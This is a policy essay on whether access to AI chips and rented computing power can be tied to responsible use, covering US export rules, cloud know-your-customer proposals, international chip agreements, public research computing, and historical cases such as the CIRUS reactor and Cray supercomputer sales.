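Conditions on rented computing power are easiest to defend when they are attached to new chip shipments. A condition that the recipient not serve certain customers works like BIS's older end-use controls, because the government can still refuse to let the chips leave the country.

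Conditions are harder to apply to chips already installed abroad. BIS says a change from a permitted to a prohibited use counts as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the same company still owns the chip and has not moved it. WilmerHale also finds the 90-day requirement unclear, because the rule does not define "significant" computing power or specify which prohibition the licence would lift. The firm considers it uncertain whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

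BIS's account of the past is the least convincing. It says that the 2023 control "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive chips themselves, and that violators should disclose voluntarily. If BIS is right, some suppliers have been breaking the law for three years by equipping data centres that mainly served Chinese developers. The phrase "for an entity" can be read this way, since someone can buy a thing for another person's use. But in October 2023, in the commentary that Mondaq quotes, BIS said it was still considering how to respond to the problem of rented computing. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) summarises guidance from as recently as May 2026 that explained the control in terms of the company receiving the chips, wherever it was located. A supplier who read those statements had good reason to think that rentals were allowed.

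BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it the authority it now says it already has. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and punish under the 2018 act. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and senators from both parties sponsored their own version. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House bill would let BIS require a licence for remote access that might pose a "serious risk" to US security or foreign policy. BIS could then regulate the rental directly, without having to treat it as a transfer of the chip.

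According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, existing law does not authorise BIS to require licences or impose penalties when foreign entities use technology remotely. The office expected BIS to need seven more employees, at a cost of $9 million up to 2030, to write the bill's regulations, process applications and find violators. It estimated that compliance and lost business would cost industry more than $206 million a year.

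BIS's support for the bill weakens the claim that the rule merely restates existing law, but it does not prove that BIS lacked the power, since an agency may ask for explicit authority to avoid a lawsuit. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not name it among the chip bills cleared for the annual defence package. If the AI OVERWATCH Act passes as part of that package, its limits on Chinese remote access will settle the question for the most advanced chips, though perhaps not for older ones such as the H100.

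### What a cloud company can find out

Renting chips has an advantage over selling them for attaching conditions, because a cloud company can close an account at any time and always knows how many chips the customer is using.

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that cloud companies check their customers much as banks do. Banks must establish who their clients are and report suspicious ones. Under the proposal, the US government would set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as technology changed. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records on them and report those that seemed high-risk. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to close the gap in the export controls and to give the government early warning when a developer of any nationality was close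 to building an unusually capable model.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Tim Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposed a larger role for cloud companies. They would protect the models on their machines from theft, keep records for the government, verify what customers were doing, and enforce the rules by limiting or refusing service.

The paper argues that cloud companies can learn two things useful for verification without reading a customer's data: how much computing a job has used and what type of job it is. They can work out the amount largely from the bill. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days. At peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips could perform at most 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the provider also measures a utilisation of 40 per cent, the figure falls to about 6 × 10²⁴. Both figures are too low for the customer to have trained a 10²⁶-FLOP model on those chips,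 so the provider could leave the customer alone.

Chip activity shows what type of job is running. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy data traffic between them. Serving users produces many small jobs, whose number rises and falls with the time of day. The difference is less clear than it was in 2024, because developers now train reasoning models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving users.

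Neither measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. A provider can see that a customer has used 10²⁶ FLOP on training, but not whether the model can find flaws in banking software or whether the developer has tested for that. This is why the power to refuse service matters in the proposal. If a government required a licence to train models above a certain size, a regulator could judge the developer's conduct, and the cloud company would only have to check for the licence and turn away anyone without one. US federal law does not require such a licence.

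Customers could get around the scheme by dividing a job among several providers, each of which would see only a part. To detect this, the providers or a government agency would have to pool the providers' records. Several of the largest AI developers own data centres, so they don't need a cloud company. The big cloud companies also have stakes in some of the AI developers they serve, which gives them a reason to be lenient.

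### The American proposal of 2024

The US government came close to adopting part of this. On 29 January 2024, BIS proposed a rule for American cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) describes the rule's two main duties. The companies would have had to verify their customers' identities and collect details such as names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer's use of the service resulted, or could result, in training a large AI model with dangerous potential.

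An American company would also have been responsible for its resellers. It would have had to investigate their failures, end the relationship if necessary, and certify every year that it and its resellers were running the checks. BIS could have exempted companies that followed good security practices.

The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the proposal. The same month, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they came from an older order on cyberattacks, but BIS had still not made them binding.

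The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 rule cover different companies, which leaves a gap. The proposal would have applied to American cloud companies, including their data centres in the United States, but not to foreign cloud companies. The 2026 rule's data-centre control applies to sites abroad, whoever owns them. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would have had to give its details under the 2024 proposal, but the 2026 control does not cover it.

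### Who the customer is and what the customer does

The November 2026 rule makes suppliers and data centres find out who their customers are and who owns them. What those customers are doing usually doesn't affect whether a licence is required. A Chinese hospital group that rented 900 H100s in Norway to train a model that reads X-rays would trigger the licence requirement. A French company could rent 35,000 in the same building, enough for a 10²⁶-FLOP run in 90 days, and train a model that helps people break into computer networks. Its supplier would not need a licence under the rule if no Chinese company was involved.

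Under the scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud*, the provider would treat these two customers the other way round. Once it had confirmed the hospital group's identity, the group's job would be too small to attract further attention. The provider would record the French company's training run, and if the law required a developer's licence, the company would have to show one before it got access to the chips.

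BIS considers the purpose of the work when it reviews a licence application, and the exception for recommender systems depends entirely on that purpose. The lack of workload checks is most obvious in this exception. A Chinese platform could tell its data centre that 5,000 chips were only ranking videos while it used some of them to train a video generator. The supplier would have filed the required report, and nobody would know it was wrong unless the data centre could tell the two jobs apart.

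## Could access depend on safety practices?

None of the published US conditions on chip exports requires a buyer to develop AI safely. Several researchers have proposed schemes that would. Most of these apply to governments. A country would have to regulate its own AI developers or lose its supply of advanced chips.

### Three agreements between states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries rather than companies. The organization would write standards with national regulators, then certify countries that put the standards into law and showed they could enforce them. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short.

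Members would enforce the AI standards by refusing to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of each member's own certificate. Countries usually prefer to let others punish a rule-breaker, but a member that kept trading with one would risk its own market access.

As an example of a standard, the paper suggests that a country license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train large models, and data centres with more than 1,000 AI chips. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, so the compute threshold would now cover many developers. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it as algorithms improved.

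Cullen O'Keefe, who had previously worked at OpenAI, gave chips a more central role. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, asks member states for three commitments:

1. **Safety regulation.** Each member makes its developers meet common standards against catastrophic risks. Developers might begin by testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Models without such abilities would fall outside the agreement.
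2. **Benefit-sharing.** The countries that gain most from AI help the others, for example with subsidised access to models, computing power to run them, or cash.
3. **Non-proliferation.** Members stop outsiders from building or obtaining high-risk models, mainly through joint export controls on chips. The controls could extend to large amounts of rented computing power and to the weights of dangerous models.

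The commitments are meant to support each other. Sharing the benefits compensates members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls keep outsiders from undercutting them with laxer rules. O'Keefe also warns that if the sharing is too generous, a country could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave. Sharing access to a model that runs in another member's data centre is safer, because the host can cut off that access.

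Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on those for nuclear energy. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large quantities of the newest AI chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. A country could regain access by fixing its regulation. Only a few states would need to participate actively, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

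| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who certifies compliance | What a country loses by failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (Trager and colleagues) | International AI Organization, with national regulators | The same organisation | Buyers for its AI products and, if members agree, imports of chips |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Member states, by negotiation | International inspectors and other members | Membership, and with it advanced chips and AI software |
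| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | International AI Agency | The same agency | Large purchases of the newest chips |

### What a chip cut-off would achieve

A country that lost its certificate would keep the chips it already had. Belfield replies that AI chips are hard to stockpile, because new generations make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Aging chips would keep the country from leading, but not from building dangerous models. A country with 32,500 H100s could still complete a 10²⁶-FLOP training run every 90 days. If algorithms kept improving 2.7-fold a year, each run two years later would produce a model that would take about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with today's methods.

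A cut-off would also affect people who had nothing to do with the violation. O'Keefe acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the material he compares them to. A hospital network or a weather service, for example, would lose its chip supply because its government had failed to supervise one AI company. Belfield's proposal would limit the damage by restricting only large quantities of the newest chips. Even so, members might hesitate to impose such a broad penalty on a friendly country, and a government that expected this would have less reason to comply.

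### Agreeing on a standard

Members may not agree on what safe development requires. O'Keefe says that what the standards should contain is an open question, partly because some of the technical problems are still unsolved. Developers train models to behave well by having people or other models judge their output, which gets harder as the output becomes too complicated for people to assess.

Governments also want different things. Trager and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where powerful states largely share the same interests. In AI, some governments might use inspections to learn about a rival's best models, and the rival would try to keep the inspectors out. Countries without leading AI companies would worry about rules written by countries that have them.

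All three proposals try to reduce the disagreement by asking for less. The standards would cover only the most capable models, and national regulators would mostly apply them, so fewer secrets would cross borders. The most advanced countries could have reserved seats on the governing board. A small group could also start alone and admit others later. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies, without China, is more likely. That would make agreement easier, but it would leave out the country whose models are closest to the American ones.

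Another option is to limit computing power directly instead of judging safety practices. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would block every training run above a set number of FLOP. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities cannot find failures that nobody has thought of. A ceiling is easier to define and measure than good conduct, but it removes the reward for being careful, since developers face the same limit however thoroughly they test their models.

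Even a clear standard can be too demanding to enforce. RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights, and the third should probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company met it. If the Secure Chips Agreement had existed then and required the third level, every country with a leading developer would have failed, including the United States. Members would have had to lower the standard, allow years to reach it, or make exceptions.

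### Would the suppliers obey their own rules?

Companies from the countries that control the chips are the most likely to get exceptions. O'Keefe expects governments to be tempted to go easy on their national champions, particularly if they see AI as important for security. He also expects them to be less willing to regulate AI that they develop themselves. Trager and colleagues' scheme does not cover AI built under direct state authority for the military or intelligence services, so a government could avoid the standards by moving a project into its defence ministry.

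In principle, the suppliers could hold each other to the rules, since no single country controls the whole supply chain. O'Keefe wants formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members. But Belfield writes that the other suppliers cooperate with US export controls partly because they value the alliance. Taiwan relies on American military support, so it seems very unlikely to refuse to make chips for an American company because US regulators had been too lenient.

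The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose is a more believable threat against the United States. American AI companies want to sell abroad, and a large market such as the European Union could turn them away without making any chips itself. Other members would have to be willing to go without the best models for a time, a considerable sacrifice if their own companies depended on those models.

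### Countries that make their own chips

Withholding chips works only on countries that need to import them. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary by a Harvard law student, warns that exclusion could backfire if the excluded states learned to make their own chips and formed a rival group. It recommends inviting any country that could stop depending on imported chips, even if its government is not like-minded. O'Keefe similarly concludes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the agreement unless China were a member.

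Belfield answers that the existing export controls already give China strong reason to smuggle chips and build its own, so the agreement would add little to the problem. In 2024 he described smuggling as relatively small and Chinese independence as years, if not decades, away. His view of smuggling has not held up well. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smugglers had brought enough chips into China by the end of 2025 for about twenty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each. His view of independence looks better, since Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

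But the threat to withhold chips from China has mostly been carried out already, so the Secure Chips Agreement would have to work there as an offer. China could get the newest chips by proving that it regulated its developers, which Belfield presents as an advantage over the present controls. It is doubtful that Beijing would accept. The Chinese government has been holding up imports of the H200, which Washington was willing to license, and it may not want its AI industry to depend on a certificate that other governments could withdraw.

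The threat of losing access is much stronger against countries that buy many chips and have no prospect of making their own, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Belfield expects these countries to resent the agreement, which, like the nuclear treaty it copies, would allow some countries to have a powerful technology and forbid it to others. Chips for Peace offers shared benefits partly to answer this complaint, and O'Keefe wants the recipient countries to take the lead in deciding what those benefits should be.

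### Conditions within one country

A government could also set safety conditions for its own companies. In Belfield's version, only developers that accept oversight could build up the huge stocks of chips needed to train the most advanced models. At first, a company would only have to tell the government about a planned training run. Later it would have to submit a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually it might need approval before training a model and again before releasing it. The government would set the standard, and independent auditors or a public AI safety institute would do the testing.

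A government can already fine companies under its jurisdiction or forbid them to release a product. Controlling chips lets it act before a company has trained a model. But a company that owns several hundred thousand chips would feel pressure only when it wanted more.

Belfield presented these steps as extensions of rules that existed in 2024. The US has since ended its requirement to report large training runs, so the first stage would need a new legal basis there. The AI OVERWATCH Act would not provide one, because its June text does not require American companies to test their models.

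A more drastic idea is the compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues described in 2024. A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market price, then resell them or rent them out at a pace it considered safe. In one example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. If AI is advancing faster than society can adapt, buyers get half of what they ordered, and the reserve buys the other half and keeps it for at least six months. The reserve could publish measures of safety and of society's preparedness, so that developers and governments would know what they had to show at the next review. It would set the standard, judge whether the industry had met it, and decide how many chips to withhold.

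The reserve would slow progress without reversing it, since developers would keep the chips they had and continue to get more. Buying half of Nvidia's output over six months, about 1.5 million chips on Epoch AI's figures, would cost some $59 billion at $40,000 each. The chips would lose value while the reserve held them, although it could earn some money by renting them out for graphics or low-risk AI work. Its purchases would probably raise prices for other buyers.

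The reserve also gives any single developer little incentive to improve safety. In the six-month example, every order is cut by the same proportion, so a company that spends heavily on safety gets no more chips than a careless competitor of the same size. The operator could instead tie each company's share to its own safety record, and the proposal allows it to refuse buyers it has not vetted. But tying shares to safety records would give officials the power to decide which AI companies grow. Sastry and colleagues note that societies rarely trust policymakers to control the pace of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether it would be wise to do so here.

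### Public computing as a reward

Governments that give away computing power can attach conditions to it without taking away anything people already have. The main American programme of this kind is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on public supercomputers and access to services donated by companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

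The original plan for the NAIRR (NAIRR Task Force, 2023) recommended an ethics board to help write criteria for judging proposals by their effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Every user would also have to complete training on these subjects before getting access and again each year.

The pilot's calls for proposals required much less. The NAIRR Pilot's first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" as a research topic, so a team that wanted to study how to make models more reliable had a better chance of getting computing time. Applicants did not have to say whether they would carry out their own work safely. Reviewers judged whether the project fitted the topic, was technically feasible and ready to start, and needed the resources. They also judged whether the team had the experience and had estimated its needs properly.

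Safety then became one topic among many. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, the call that opened in May 2024 had 13 focus areas, one of which was research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. By September 2025 there were six, and the closest to safety covered both scientific discovery and AI "interpretability, security and trust" (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*).

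| | Task Force plan, 2023 | First call, 2024 | Guidance, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics or safety in the review of proposals | Privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Safety as a preferred research topic | Security and trust within one of six preferred topics |
| Ethics training | Compulsory, renewed yearly | Not listed | Not listed |
| What applicants declare about risk | For the ethics board to help define | Restrictions on code and data, such as export controls or medical privacy | The same kinds of restriction |
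| Follow-up | Public project register, a way to report concerns | Two short updates and a three-page final report | Brief progress reports and a final report |

The declarations about code and data help the programme match a project with a suitable computer, but they do not show whether the finished model could be dangerous. The reports give the programme a team's own account of its work, but the listed requirements include no independent check on how anyone uses the model afterwards.

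The programme's firmest condition on conduct is that projects must share their results with the research community, and one of its preferred topics in 2025 was creating open-source models and tools. Sharing results is a reasonable return for public money, and it lets other scientists find mistakes. But a team that had trained a model with dangerous abilities might need to keep the weights private, and the programme's terms would push it towards releasing them.

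Stricter conditions would not restrain the largest developers, because they do not need the programme. The publicly funded computers that Michael and Middelkoop list had about 1,360 H100-class chips at five sites. That is 4 per cent of the number needed for a 10²⁶-FLOP run in 90 days, and many projects share the chips. One request that the guidance cites as excellent was for 50,000 GPU-hours, or 23 chips running for 90 days.

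Even a small award of computing time can be enough to train a model that matters for safety. A training run of 10²³ FLOP, the level at which the 2023 executive order required reports on biological models, takes about 70,000 H100-hours. That is at most about three times as much computing as the model request. Export controls are not a practical way to oversee projects this small, but a public programme already reviews a proposal for each one. It could ask biologists whether their model might help someone design a pathogen, and send the few worrying cases to a specialist. The NAIRR Task Force's ethics review might have missed these cases, since its criteria dealt with privacy and civil rights.

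The National Science Foundation now has a chance to add such a question because it is turning the pilot into a permanent programme, as GovExec (2026) reported in September. It is also setting up an operations centre, which will coordinate the programme and, according to NSF, run its national portal.

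## Why is a promise of responsible use hard to rely on?

A buyer promises to use chips responsibly before using them, so officials who rely on the promise have to predict what the buyer will do. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could steer computing power towards safe and beneficial uses. To do that well, a government needs to know reliably, in advance, who will do good with the chips and who will do harm. Sastry and colleagues expect trouble even with a scheme that only gives cheap computing power to those who lack it, because officials would have to find out whether it reached the intended people and keep others from taking it.

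A signed declaration is weak evidence of how an applicant will use the chips. An applicant who plans to misuse them has every reason to sign, and its form will look much like an honest applicant's.

### What would count as a breach

A promise is hard to enforce unless both sides agree on what would break it. Suppose two developers promise to use their chips responsibly. One publishes its model's weights so that outside researchers can look for flaws. The other considers this reckless, because anyone can then remove the safeguards, so it keeps its weights private and lets no outsider test the model. Each could accuse the other of breaking the promise, even if both made it sincerely.

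A narrower promise, such as "no military use", is clearer but can still be disputed. *Export Controls* (GAO, 1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes government reviews of proposed supercomputer sales to buyers that exporters believed were civilian. The US arms control agency objected to 39 sales to China, 29 of them to telecommunications buyers. Its officials said these buyers had close ties to the Chinese military, which could use the computers to help command its forces. A telephone company that carries both civilian and military calls could honestly describe its business as civilian.

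A computer's hardware also doesn't show whether the buyer will use it responsibly, because the same machine can do both civilian and military work. In the 1980s, when the United States and India were negotiating over a supercomputer, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* noted that the machine could predict the weather or design nuclear weapons. Johnson (2000), a GAO official's testimony to the Senate, includes a list of military uses that puts weather forecasting in the same performance band as advanced aircraft design and the study of blasts on underground structures.

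A trained AI model can also have both good and harmful uses. A security company might train a model to help it find and fix flaws in software. Someone who later gets the model's weights could use it to break into computers, even though the company was honest about its purpose.

### After the signature

A buyer that honestly promises responsible use can still change its plans later, and the chips can stay in use for years. It might run short of money and rent its chips to a customer it would once have refused, or its government might order it to help with military work. New owners might also judge risk differently.

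Checks may end long before the chips stop working. Under a 1998 arrangement, China would not allow anyone to verify the use of an American supercomputer more than six months after it arrived, according to Johnson. After that, a buyer could change how it used the computer without an inspection detecting it.

The supplier's government can also drop its conditions. *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*, by the Wisconsin Project, a group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, reports that the United States raised the performance level at which a computer counted as a supercomputer. Machines below the new level no longer needed a security plan, so officials could approve the sale of one of these machines to an Israeli site that American staff could not enter. They had earlier voted against the same sale.

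The party that signs the promise is often not the one that uses the chips. A data-centre owner's promise reaches the cloud company, the developer and the model's users only if each company passes it on, and a person who misuses the finished model probably doesn't know the promise exists.

The same problem arose with earlier computer exports. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that some exporters' records listed resellers as the final users. One company gave the purpose of several computers as "resale". GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), which covered many goods with both civilian and military uses, found that only 5 of the 25 foreign companies its auditors visited had a copy of their licence conditions. When asked for the conditions, one Indian company produced its sales contract. Exporters must now pass conditions on in writing, which addresses that failure but not the problem of customers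 further down the chain.

### Who judges the promise

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which grants export licences, is not set up to judge AI safety. It justified its January 2026 rule for China by citing the national security benefits of American leadership in AI, and a buyer's safety tests are not part of that reasoning.

The grounds for objecting to a sale can be narrow. In the supercomputer reviews of 1998 and 1999, the State Department objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies over human rights concerns. GAO reports that the Commerce Department disputed whether this was a valid reason, since the official guidance was about diversion to military users and weapons programmes. Commerce would probably have given the same answer to an objection that a buyer was careless about safety.

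Government agencies can disagree about security too. In 1992, the State and Commerce departments supported selling a supercomputer to China's national weather service, but the Pentagon warned of military uses, according to *China Computer Sale Causes Split* (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

Judging AI safety also takes expertise that export inspectors may lack. GAO surveyed the Commerce Department agents who had visited foreign buyers from 2000 to 2002. It reported in 2004 that more than three-quarters of those who replied had no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other fields that together made up 89 per cent of the checks. The US government now has specialists in AI testing, including the centre that examined Kimi K3. But that centre examined a finished model, and officials must decide on a licence before the buyer has trained anything on the new chips.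 The applicant's earlier models would be some guide.

### Screening a thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for AI chips and 20 of them would misuse the chips. If officials' checks catch 80 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the other 980, they will flag 16 companies that would misuse the chips and 49 that would not.

| | Would misuse the chips | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
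| Refused | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Approved | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Three-quarters of the refusals go to companies that would have done no harm, because there are so many more harmless applicants that refusing 5 per cent of them produces more refusals than refusing 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. If only 2 applicants in 1,000 were dangerous, about 97 per cent of the refusals would be mistakes.

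The screening still achieves something. Without it, 2 per cent of the companies with chips would misuse them, and with it the share falls to 0.4 per cent. Whether this justifies the 49 wrongful refusals depends on how much harm is at stake. Let M be the average harm from one misuse and R the cost of wrongly refusing one company. The screening is worthwhile, leaving aside what it costs to run, if:

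16M > 49R

The screening is therefore justified only if one misuse is at least about three times as bad as one wrongful refusal. Stricter screening is harder to justify. Suppose officials could catch 19 of the 20 misusers, but only by flagging 20 per cent of the harmless companies, or 196. They would stop three more misusers, though one would still get chips, and they would refuse 147 more harmless companies. One misuse would then have to be at least 49 times as bad as one wrongful refusal. That is easy to believe of an attack that could kill thousands of people, but much harder to believe of a skipped safety test.

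The 80 per cent figure is probably too high if officials rely mainly on declarations, which catch only applicants who are unwilling to lie. To catch those who do lie, officials need other evidence, such as ownership records, intelligence or the buyer's past conduct.

Officials would also struggle to find out how accurate their screening was. A company they refuse gets no chips, so nobody learns what it would have done with them. A company that misuses its chips may hide it. In the supercomputer reviews, agencies considered 938 proposed sales to supposedly civilian buyers and objected to 101, according to GAO. They later licensed 16 of the 101, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision. These numbers don't show how many of the 101 buyers would have misused a computer.

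The objections suggest that government checks on exporters' judgments are useful. Nine of them concerned buyers that had already received American supercomputers without a licence, because exporters had been responsible for judging whether a buyer was civilian. GAO took this as a sign that the government's review was working. But four of the nine objections followed from sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in May 1998, which weakens the evidence, because those sales might have raised no objection a year earlier.

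### When a promise deters

A promise may change a buyer's behaviour even if it tells officials little about the buyer's character. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise if the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain:

p × F > G

To deter a company from breaking its promise, the penalty multiplied by the chance that the authorities detect the breach must exceed what the company gains. For example, if a company could earn $20 million by secretly renting its chips to a banned customer, and the chance of detection were 5 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million ÷ 0.05, or $400 million.

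| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a gain of $20 million |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than $2 billion |
| 5% | More than $400 million |
| 20% | More than $100 million |
| 50% | More than $40 million |

The formula is correct only if every detected breach is punished. If the authorities punished only half of the breaches they detected, every penalty in the table would have to double.

Large fines don't always deter, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If the buyer is a subsidiary with assets of $30 million, no fine will deter it unless the chance of detection is above two in three. A government may also be unable to collect a fine from a company abroad. It can more easily refuse to license more chips, because that doesn't require a foreign court. That threat would deter a cloud company that buys new chips every year far more than a buyer that needs only one cluster for one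 project.

Real companies have other reasons to keep their word, including their reputation and the conscience of their staff. But those reasons are weakest for the few applicants that officials most need to deter.

Past practice suggests that a detection rate of 5 per cent is not too pessimistic. From 2000 to 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for exports to countries of concern, such as China, India and Russia. GAO found that 99 per cent had conditions attached, and that officials made checks after delivery on 428, or about 6 per cent. A check could easily miss a breach. Officials rated 62 of the checks favourable although no agent had seen the item. Officials concentrated on the most sensitive goods, so some buyers were more likely to be visited, and investigators also had tips and other sources. Even so, Commerce officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement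 cases had begun with one of these checks.

### The CIRUS reactor

The best-known failure of a peaceful-use promise involved a research reactor, later named CIRUS, that Canada agreed to provide to India in April 1956 as part of an aid programme. *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), an archive's summary of the agreement, says India was to use the reactor for peaceful purposes only. The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. A State Department telegram (1970) quotes the contract, which allowed India to use the heavy water only for research into and use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes".

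Canada had only weak means of checking on the fuel it supplied to India. India's own atomic energy commission kept the records and carried out the inspections, though it agreed to a joint audit if Canada asked for one. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) explains that the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, came from spent fuel from the CIRUS reactor.

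India denied breaking its promise, calling the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India and the United States had known for years that they interpreted the promise differently. In November 1970, the United States warned India that it would not regard using plutonium from CIRUS in any explosive as peaceful. India replied that it did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, according to Firstpost.

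*Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), a State Department cable dated the day of the test, found "no dissimulation" in what India had said about its plans. Indian officials had spoken openly of studying nuclear explosions, and a year earlier Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had mentioned research on the geological effects of nuclear explosives. India had not needed to lie, because the agreements never defined "peaceful".

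The suppliers also failed to predict what India would do. Earlier in the 1970s, Canada told American diplomats it had no evidence that India intended to carry out a nuclear test. A State Department cable records the Canadian view that India was keeping its options open and could not move towards a test without giving some sign. American intelligence agencies could not tell whether India had decided to test. The Wilson Center, which published documents from the period, quotes an official review that blamed poor communication. Each agency had assumed that another was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions.

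The test came eighteen years after the promise, and CIRUS kept running until 2010, according to the National Security Archive. Threatening a fine would have made little sense, since the buyer was a government and its gain was not mainly financial.

### Supercomputers sold with conditions

American supercomputers are a closer comparison with AI chips, and their record is more mixed. In October 1987, the United States agreed to sell India a Cray XMP-14 for about $20 million, which India wanted for monsoon research. It had refused to sell the more powerful XMP-24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told parliament that the two models had identical processors and differed in capacity (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987)). The United States therefore limited the machine as well as its use.

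The United States did not rely on India's word about how it would use its Cray computer. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer was under direct American security at the weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. The restriction held at least once. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian newspaper report that scientists working on a combat aircraft and missiles were refused when they asked to use the computer for urgent calculations. Cray's officials had a commercial reason to repeat this story, but the newspaper had presented it as a complaint about American high-handedness, so it was probably not invented to make the safeguards look good.

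Cray built another supercomputer, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years about how to keep India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. By then it had spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission, and had sold machines to two research institutes in Russia.

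The Param was probably less impressive than that figure suggests. In 1998, GAO reported that India still lagged well behind the United States in supercomputers, and that American officials had not been allowed to test the Param's speed. An engineer who had helped adapt a weather program for it told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact, though by then he worked for Cray's owner. India's main nuclear research centre had built its own supercomputer but still wanted a Cray for high-speed work. The Indian machines let weapons researchers work without American conditions, but they did not fully replace American computers.

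Meanwhile, the United States was selling many more supercomputers with much less supervision. From 1996, for most buyers in countries of concern, it let exporters decide whether the buyer was civilian. In 1997, exporters sold several machines without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then required exporters to give notice of such sales and the Commerce Department to check every computer after delivery. The table shows the first year's results, using GAO figures.

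| Destination | Supercomputers exported, November 1997 to November 1998 | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China refused all checks until June 1998, when it agreed to them on the terms that a Chinese ministry would carry them out and the government could decline a request. A later US programme let approved Chinese buyers import some goods without individual licences if they accepted reviews of their records and premises. But the two governments had reached no agreement on visits to those premises, according to a GAO finding reported by eWeek.

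All 104 completed checks were favourable, but an unfinished one found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. These visits could therefore catch diversion, but they were much less useful for finding out how a computer was being used. Experts at American nuclear laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal this, and that uncovering it would require a costly and intrusive study of the computer's internal data.

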